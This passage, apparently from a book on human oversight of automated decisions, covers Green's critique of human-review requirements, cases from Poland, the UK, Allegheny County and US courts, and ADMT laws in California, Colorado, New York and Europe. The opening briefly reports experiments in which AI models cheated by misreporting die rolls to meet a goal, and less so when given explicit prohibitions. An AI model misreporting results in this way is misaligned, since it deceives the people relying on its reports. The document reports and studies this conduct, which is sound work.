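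Explicit instructions have the most direct experimental support, though the experiments measured honesty rather than careful checking. People cheated less when they had to state rules than when they set a goal. The models also cheated less when the researchers added a prohibition. The most effective one came at the end of the user's instructions and specifically forbade misreporting the rolls. A general reminder about fairness reduced cheating much less in three of the four models. An employer could similarly require staff to tell a hiring agent which checks it must make, instead of telling it to fill the post quickly. But such rules take time to write, and they can't anticipate every applicant the way rules for a die roll can cover all six outcomes.

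## Human review of algorithms in government

Unlike an applicant rejected by Ben's hiring software, who can apply to another clinic, a defendant awaiting trial or a parent accused of neglect can't choose another government. Lawmakers therefore often require a person to review an algorithm's recommendations, hoping the reviewer will catch mistakes and consider circumstances the algorithm leaves out.

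*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. It sorts them by what they require or recommend.

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
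|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Any nominal human step avoids the limit |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's rules for high-impact federal decisions | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

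Documents that call for meaningful human input usually require reviewers to have the authority and competence to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

### Green's two objections

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores also led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This undermines a main reason for having a human reviewer, which is to consider what the score leaves out.

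Green also sees a contradiction in governments adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff, then asking the same staff to check the predictions. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help if she recognises the cases in which she knows more than the algorithm, but Green's evidence suggests that people are usually bad at recognising them.

Regulators are more hopeful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends training for reviewers, clear interfaces and explainable decisions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Green doubts that explanations help. In the experiments described earlier, explanations helped only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem, which may seldom be true of predictions about someone's future.

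Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their discretion in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

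The reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

These examples show how officials can use human review as an excuse, but not how often a review requirement leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Without the requirement, some agencies might have abandoned their tools, but others might have automated the whole decision.

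### Institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the agency that adopts the algorithm. The agency would have to complete three steps before using the algorithm.

1. **Justify using the algorithm.** Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.
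2. **Show that the proposed oversight works.** Developers would test how people use the algorithm in experiments, preferably with members of the public first and then with the staff who would use it. The agency could adopt it only if it improved their decisions, and would have to keep monitoring how they used it.
3. **Obtain democratic approval.** The agency would publish its evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

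Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all decisions that need little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In the mixed cases, people would decide unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

Requiring approval before an algorithm is used puts the burden of proof on those who want to use it, while officials who work without one don't have to show that they decide well. If those officials decide badly, a long approval process prolongs the harm. One reason to accept the delay is that a faulty algorithm can repeat the same error across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

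### Unemployed people in Poland

A Polish system illustrates both of Green's objections. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to divide unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The first was for people who could probably find work quickly, and the second for people who needed more support, such as training. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, and job centres offered them little help in practice. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

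A clerk interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists, including a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. The software combined these answers with information already on file, such as age and education, and recommended a profile. The clerk could accept the profile without explanation but had to justify changing it.

Clerks in Poland rarely overrode the algorithm. Early statistics in *Poland*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, put the override rate at just under 1%, and *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) put it below 4%. AlgorithmWatch explains that clerks mostly lacked time to consider each case in detail, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

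Despite the low rate, 44% of local job centres in a government evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The ministry had also designed the scoring to produce a preset split between the profiles, not to measure what people needed. An internal report from 2013 called for a split of roughly 20%, 60% and 20%, and the developers adjusted the formula on pilot data to match it. Clerks' agreement with the recommendations therefore could not show whether the profiles gave people the right help.

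The official rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks sometimes chose answers to influence the result, which could get them the profile they wanted without recording or justifying an override. In many offices the computer's result was effectively final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on the reviewer's mental limitations. None of these figures measures whether people got better help when a clerk changed their profile.

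Poland also shows that Green's third step would have to let an elected body see the scoring formula and any later changes to it, as well as the law that authorises it. Parliament approved a law creating the profiles, but the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access in court. The ministry later adjusted the formula to change the size of each group, and expected this to affect more than a tenth of all unemployed people. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting profiling as scientific progress hid a change in people's social rights.

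Poland's law on profiling unemployed people gave them no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention. In 2018, the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified what data the system could use. The government then abolished profiling.

### Having to explain only a rejection

The Polish rule made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one. The UK Home Office appears to have a similar rule for its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents disclosed by the Home Office, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, conditions of immigration bail and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which allows EU citizens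 to stay in the UK if they lived there before Brexit.

Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, in August 2025. The group attached the Home Office's manuals and training guide so the regulator could check its reading of the rule. Lawyers for some of the migrants affected supported the complaint, saying that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

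This evidence concerns a rule and comes from the tool's critics. It doesn't show how long officials spend on a case, how often they reject IPIC's advice or whether they are right to. Requiring officials to explain rejections can also be sensible, since it discourages careless or prejudiced ones. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers should test.

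A busy official can avoid extra work by agreeing with the tool. When officials accept a recommendation without recording reasons, the migrant's lawyer also has little to challenge, and the official's manager can't tell whether anyone considered the case. The Home Office could instead require reasons for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the official agreed with the tool. Agreeing would then save officials no work, and they need not write more in total.

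### Judges who override often

Unlike the Polish clerks, American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Many of them see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial, but they don't have to follow it. Green cites studies from several places, including one by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges frequently detained people whom the tool had recommended releasing.

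He also cites evidence that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) summarises a 2019 study by Albright that found two reasons the racial gap in detention grew after judges began using a risk-scoring tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

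Green concludes that judges typically override in harmful ways. The racial gap is a serious reason to think so, because unequal use of discretion can cancel out the consistency that a score is supposed to bring. The higher detention rate is weaker evidence, because a judge may know something relevant that the score omits, and nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that review is working, and their rarity in Poland doesn't prove that the tool there was good.

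### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculated from government records about the family. Workers also knew what the caller had said and could look at the records themselves. The algorithm flagged a case if a child scored at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without an investigation.

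A technical fault then made some database searches return zeros, so workers saw some incorrect scores. Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. They studied 10,946 referrals from the 17 months after the tool's introduction and 12,680 from before it, excluding cases that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65% before its introduction, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. (The remaining 23% of cases that deserved a flag don't give an override rate, because the fault often kept the flag from appearing.)

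But workers did not simply follow the score. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 70% higher than for cases with the same correct score and no error. These investigations were also more likely to be justified, as the odds that the county would offer services to the family or reopen an earlier case were almost three times as high. Workers had apparently noticed risks that the score missed.

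They may have been worse at overriding mistaken flags. In 41 cases, the fault produced a flag in error. Workers seemed to investigate these cases more often than similar ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict 1% threshold for significance, but together they suggest that requiring a supervisor's approval to override a flag led to some unnecessary investigations. This casts some doubt on the finding in an earlier paper with the same title (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) that workers departed from incorrect scores even when this required approval.

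The fault did not affect families at random, which complicates all these comparisons. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk than even their corrected scores indicated. That would make the workers' corrections look larger than they were, although workers who followed the score alone could not have noticed the extra risk. Officials also decide whether to offer services, so an offer isn't proof that a child was in danger. The study has no outcomes for calls that workers chose not to investigate, so it can't show whether they were right to close cases with high scores.

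Fogliato and colleagues suggest that access to the original records helped, because those records were often correct even when the score was not. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who learn the job with the tool might be less able to spot a bad score, just as programmers who let an AI write their code learned less about debugging.

Workers also reduced the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of cases by itself, the county would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a 15-point gap. Workers using the algorithm investigated 62% and 53%, a nine-point gap, but the gap was also nine points before the county had the tool (68% and 59%). A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the groups may differ in how much danger the children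 face, and the official records that would measure this may themselves reflect unequal treatment.

Green mentions Allegheny as an exception to the general pattern. The case weakens his argument that an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that leaves out something important. No county could build everything a caller might say into a score in advance, but Allegheny's workers could combine the score with what callers told them.

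### What an override rate can reveal

Agencies often record how many recommendations their staff reject, because the software can count rejections automatically. In this invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases. Each case has a right and a wrong answer, and staff in both offices reject the same share of recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's errors | 30 | 200 |
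| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 24 | 24 |
| Errors that staff accept | 6 | 176 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 12 | 182 |

Two offices can both have an override rate of 3% even if one has a good algorithm and careful reviewers, while the other has a poor algorithm and staff who accept 88% of its errors. If 80% of the overrides in each office are correct, even an auditor who examined every override would find no difference.

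The auditor needs to check the recommendations that staff accepted. She could take a random sample and give the files to experienced officials who can't see the algorithm's advice. In 100 accepted cases, they should find about 18 errors in Office B and probably one or none in Office A. Where there is no agreed right answer, as with the Polish profiles, two officials could judge each file separately. If the two agree with each other much more often than with the accepted recommendation, the original staff were probably deferring to the algorithm.

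Other records can help. Software can log how long a reviewer spent on a case and whether she opened the original documents, but a quick decision may just mean the case was easy. A log of changed answers would reveal hidden overrides like those by the Polish clerks, but it would also include honest corrections. Known faults, like the one in Allegheny, are especially useful because an agency can check whether reviewers override the algorithm more often when it is wrong.

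A minimum override rate would be a bad solution. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the decisions. Suppose a regulator told Office A to override 10% of recommendations. Staff would have to reject 70 more, but only six uncorrected errors remain, so at least 64 of the new overrides would be wrong, and the office's total number of wrong decisions would rise from 12 to at least 70.

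### Testing review before relying on it

Allegheny County had no evidence that its hotline workers could correct the algorithm until the software broke after they had begun using it. Green wants agencies to have such evidence before workers start using an algorithm, but the experiments he proposes may not provide it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that hotline workers may treat an imaginary call differently from a real report of abuse, and that deliberately showing them wrong scores about real children would be unethical.

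An agency could avoid both problems by first running the algorithm without showing staff its recommendations while they decide real cases as usual, much as Penda's software checked the records of officers who did not see its alerts. The agency would learn how often staff and the algorithm disagreed, and independent officials could judge a sample of those disagreements. The agency could then show the recommendations to randomly chosen teams and compare their decisions with the other teams' decisions. This would take longer than a laboratory test, but it would measure how staff use the algorithm with their real caseloads and under the actual override rule.

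An elected body would then have results to examine before it voted. Its approval could not replace those results, because voters may tolerate errors that affect people they distrust. Poland's ministry defended keeping its scoring secret by suggesting that unemployed people would cheat if they knew the rules. A legislature that shared this suspicion might have approved the formula even after reading it.

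## Laws that separate assisting a decision from replacing it

Most of the policies Green examined require a person to take part in government decisions. In laws for private businesses, the role of a human reviewer often determines whether the law applies at all. A business that replaces human judgement with software has duties to the people affected, such as telling them about the software, unless a person takes enough part in the decision to meet the legal test of *human involvement*.

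Distinguishing between assisting a decision and replacing it lets lawmakers regulate software that rejects thousands of people with no human review, without regulating every manager who looks at a score. But it gives businesses a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as any computerised tool that works on personal information and either replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer to count, she must:

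1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The first and third parts concern what the reviewer is able to do, while the second concerns what she actually does and comes close to describing consultation. No part measures how much the AI influenced the result, so the rules don't cover software whose reviewer studies every file and then agrees with the AI every time. They do cover a crude score that nobody looks at, and even a spreadsheet if it replaces human decision-making.

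The rules apply to "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but they exempt many small businesses. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a company only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A single clinic might be exempt, so suppose that Ben, the recruiter who checks an AI's ratings, works for a large Californian chain of clinics.

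### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency originally wanted a wider definition. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, and its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) kept that phrase. The phrase meant using the output as a key factor in a person's decision. Ben's software would have been covered even if he read every application carefully, as long as the ratings were a key factor in his decisions.

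In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency changed "facilitate" to "replace" in its definition of automated decisionmaking technology and added the three-part test. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, make the rules simpler to implement and bring them closer to laws elsewhere. The agency also removed insurance and criminal justice from its definition of a significant decision. It may revisit both definitions.

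The agency's board approved the result unanimously in July 2025, after what Bloomberg Law calls strong industry pushback. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that voters had not asked for protections weakened by large companies, but accepted that Californians would still be better protected than people in most states.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records the arguments about the change. Critics pointed out that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, so adding a person doesn't make a system safe. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency refused to add those words, saying that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It added that a business can't exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying.

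Business groups had the opposite worry, that no reviewer could look at everything "relevant". They suggested that following a company protocol on what to check should be enough. The agency kept the word "relevant" but replied that reviewers do not have to consider all the information.

The critics are right about over-reliance, but under the wider definition the clinic would have had the same duties whether Ben read the applications or just clicked through them, so the rules would have given it no reason to pay for the reading. The final version rewards careful review, provided the agency can tell it from careless review.

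### What businesses must do from January 2027

Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will have three main duties to the people affected:

- They must give notice before using the technology. The notice has to explain the purpose, how the technology works and how its output affects the decision.
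- They must let people opt out, with some exceptions.
- If someone asks, they must explain how the technology processed her information, what output it produced about her and how they used it.

Separate rules require a business to assess whether the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits before it starts using ADMT in this way.

If a person takes part in the decision but fails the three-part test, the notice must describe that person's role. To comply, the clinic would have to tell applicants that Ben approves rankings without analysing the applications, not just that "our recruiters review every ranking".

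The right to opt out has exceptions. A business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer who considers the information they send and can overturn the decision. Employers also need not offer it when they use the technology only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to learn how the software scored her but not to insist that a person decide.

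### Two hundred rankings in an hour

Suppose Ben approves an AI's rankings of 200 applicants in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. At his usual ten minutes per application, reading them all would take more than 33 hours.

He passes the first part of the test if he knows what the rankings measure and what they leave out. He passes the third if he can move an applicant up or down, although his authority would be doubtful if his manager reversed every change. But he almost certainly fails the second for most applicants, because 18 seconds is barely enough time to open an application, let alone analyse it alongside the ranking. The clinic would then be using ADMT and would have to give applicants notice and access.

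The rules set no minimum time, so the average doesn't settle every case. If the job requires a nursing licence and an applicant has none, Ben can confirm that in a few seconds. He might instead spend 40 minutes on four borderline applicants and skim the other 196 in the remaining 20 minutes. Since the rules concern decisions about individual people, he could pass the test for those four and fail it for most of the rest.

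An investigator applying the second part would want to know which applications Ben opened and for how long, rather than how many rankings he changed.

Passing the test also wouldn't prove that Ben improved the shortlist. He could spend the full 33 hours on the applications and make it worse, as recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did when they overruled a more accurate AI. The test measures whether a person took part, which matters if applicants value a human decision for its own sake, but it is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

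### Real review or a nominal reviewer

The clinic can lawfully avoid the duties by giving Ben enough time to review the applications properly. It could also keep him at 200 an hour and call him a reviewer, hoping that nobody checks. According to a law-firm article in the National Law Review, sufficient human involvement lets businesses use the technology and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities". This is a fair reading of the rules, and the article doesn't recommend sham reviews. Businesses therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer, but the article doesn't show how many will add one who does nothing.

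A third option is to admit that the software decides. The clinic would have to write a notice, assess the risks and answer requests for access, but much of that work takes about as long for 200 applicants as for 20,000, while real review takes ten minutes for each additional applicant. For a large employer that qualifies for the hiring exception, openly automating the decision may well be cheaper than having recruiters review each applicant. Where the AI is more accurate than the recruiters, it may also produce better decisions.

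A nominal reviewer still suits the clinic best if it expects no inspection, or if it would be embarrassed to tell applicants that software chooses its staff. Applicants have the best reason to complain, but they are badly placed to expose this. If the clinic decides that Ben counts as human involvement, it sends no ADMT notice, so they may never learn that software ranked them.

### New York City's hiring law

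The California Privacy Protection Agency reports that some critics in California argued businesses had already used this strategy to get around New York City's Local Law 144. That law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, which sounds broader than California's definition.

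The city's rules then narrowed that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement. The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight, even if the score often decides who gets the job.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for signs that the employers were following the law. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

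These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, some may have decided that their recruiters' involvement put them outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these groups apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to publish anything. The study is therefore good evidence that the law produced little public information, but it doesn't show how many employers used human involvement to avoid complying.

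It also can't show whether the law made hiring fairer. The audits compare how often a tool selects or highly scores people of different sexes and racial groups. They don't have to test whether the tool identifies good employees, and an employer can publish an audit without fixing anything. To measure the law's effect on applicants, researchers would need hiring records from before and after it took effect, preferably including records from comparable employers elsewhere.

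California could avoid part of New York's problem by requiring any business that relies on human involvement to record who reviewed each decision and what they looked at. An investigator could start with these records, though they would not prove that the reviewer thought carefully.

### Colorado's wider definition

After California finished its rules, Colorado took a different approach. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with one that covers technology used to "make, guide or assist" decisions about people. The new law imposes duties when the technology's output "materially influences" a decision on a subject such as employment, lending, healthcare or insurance. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect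 the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

In Colorado, Ben's employer would probably have legal duties even if he read all 200 applications, because the rankings would still affect whom he chose. Hiring a nominal reviewer would do little to help the employer avoid those duties. It would have a better chance of avoiding them by claiming that the rankings had no real influence, or that the tool only organises information for human review, since the law excludes such tools.

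It is difficult to prove that an AI influenced a decision when the person agreed with it, since they might have reached the same answer alone. In August 2026, Colorado's regulators proposed rules to address this. The rules would presume that a score or ranking had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matched it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The business could rebut the presumption, perhaps with records showing that the person exercised independent judgement.

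The presumption would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, but it would also cover many decisions in which a careful reviewer agreed with an accurate AI. A business might then encourage reviewers to depart from good advice, or to record independent judgement they had not exercised. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked Colorado in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption in its October draft to match the statute.

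Colorado also uses human review as a remedy, allowing a person affected by an unfavourable decision to ask for review by someone with the authority to override it. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules adopted on 19 November require this review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, given the possible harm, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A business that refuses a review must support the refusal with specific evidence.

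Reviewing only the cases that people dispute takes far less of Ben's time than checking all 200, and applicants can supply facts that the software lacked. But people who don't understand the notice, or have given up, will not ask for a review. The reviewer will also see the original decision first and may anchor on it.

Colorado's law and California's duties both take effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order restricts enforcement of Colorado's law while a lawsuit continues. Neither state therefore has a record of compliance yet, or evidence that its approach leads to better decisions.

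### European laws

*California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, notes that the human involvement test brings California closer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

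Green objected to the word "solely" because any nominal human step could get around the limit. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

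The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If the court had counted only the lender's final step as the decision, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

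The reasoning in SCHUFA depends on how much the score influences the result, which California's test doesn't measure. Suppose a loan officer in California analyses each applicant's file and has the authority to ignore the score, but almost never does. Her review would probably count as human involvement. In the EU, the same pattern of decisions could show that the lender draws strongly on the score. After SCHUFA, California's rules are only partly consistent with the EU's approach, although the California Privacy Protection Agency describes them as consistent. The EU test is also uncertain, because the court did not define "strongly" and an officer may rarely depart from the score just because it is good.

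The UK copied the GDPR into its own law before leaving the EU's system and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

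The UK Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as organisations tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter limits. Because the Act makes it easier to automate openly, organisations have less reason to add a token human reviewer, but the law relies more on people to challenge bad decisions afterwards.

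Unlike these tests, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Adding a reviewer doesn't remove the developers' duties, because those duties include providing for oversight. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so there is no record of compliance with them either.

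| Law | When it applies | Effect of real human review |
|---|---|---|
| California's ADMT rules | Software replaces human decision-making | Duties lapse |
| Colorado's ADMT Act | Output materially influences a decision | Duties usually remain |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision is solely automated | Limits usually lapse, but SCHUFA can extend them to a score |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Safeguards for automated decisions lapse |
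| EU AI Act, Article 14 | System is high-risk | Duties remain |

Even when a system fully complies with Article 14, an overseer who is able to catch its mistakes may still miss them. An override button is useful only if the overseer recognises when to press it, and the Act's design requirements can't guarantee that.

### Decisions reserved for professionals

Lawmakers can also reserve a decision for a qualified person. A business then cannot take on extra duties instead of providing real review, because leaving the decision to AI is illegal.

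A 2024 California law, SB 1120, lets health insurers use AI when they consider whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI must not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law describes the reviewer's task more precisely than California's ADMT rules, which refer to "relevant" information, and it requires expertise in the medical question as well as an understanding of the software.

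The restriction still allows an insurer to let software approve treatment. This selective automation is based on who bears the consequences of an error. A wrong approval costs the insurer money and may lead to unnecessary treatment, but a wrong denial can leave a patient without needed care. Letting software handle easy approvals could also give doctors more time for cases that might end in refusal.

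However, a doctor can be a nominal reviewer too. If an insurer sends her a queue of cases that the AI has marked for refusal and expects 200 decisions an hour, she faces the same problem as Ben. Although she could lose her licence, she still doesn't have enough time to review each case.

Signatures on denial letters would show whether insurers had met the literal requirements of SB 1120. To show that patients were better off, researchers would need different evidence, such as whether independent doctors found fewer wrongful denials after the law took effect than before. California already lets patients ask outside doctors to review certain denials, so the share those doctors overturn would be useful evidence, though imperfect, because patients who appeal are not typical and insurers may have changed other practices at the same time. No such comparison appears to have been published.

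A 2025 Illinois law on AI therapy bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from conducting therapeutic communication with clients. Licensed professionals can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for some support work such as keeping notes, but they need the client's consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the professional must review and approve it.

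The case for this law is that therapy depends on things a client may never type, such as a change in manner that a professional can notice. A bad response to someone in crisis can also be dangerous, and a professional answers to a licensing board. The case against it is that some people can't find or afford a therapist. Without an AI therapist, they may have only a general chatbot that wasn't designed for clinical use, or no help at all. The experiments on personal advice described earlier don't settle this, because they didn't compare AI therapy with a human therapist or a waiting list.

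If companies stopped offering AI therapy in Illinois, that would be evidence of compliance, but it would not show what happened to their users. Some might find a therapist, while others might turn to an ordinary chatbot. Researchers could compare symptoms, use of crisis services and access to care in Illinois with those in similar states, before and after the ban. They would also need to follow people who never reached a clinic, because those people have the most to lose if the law removes a service without providing another.
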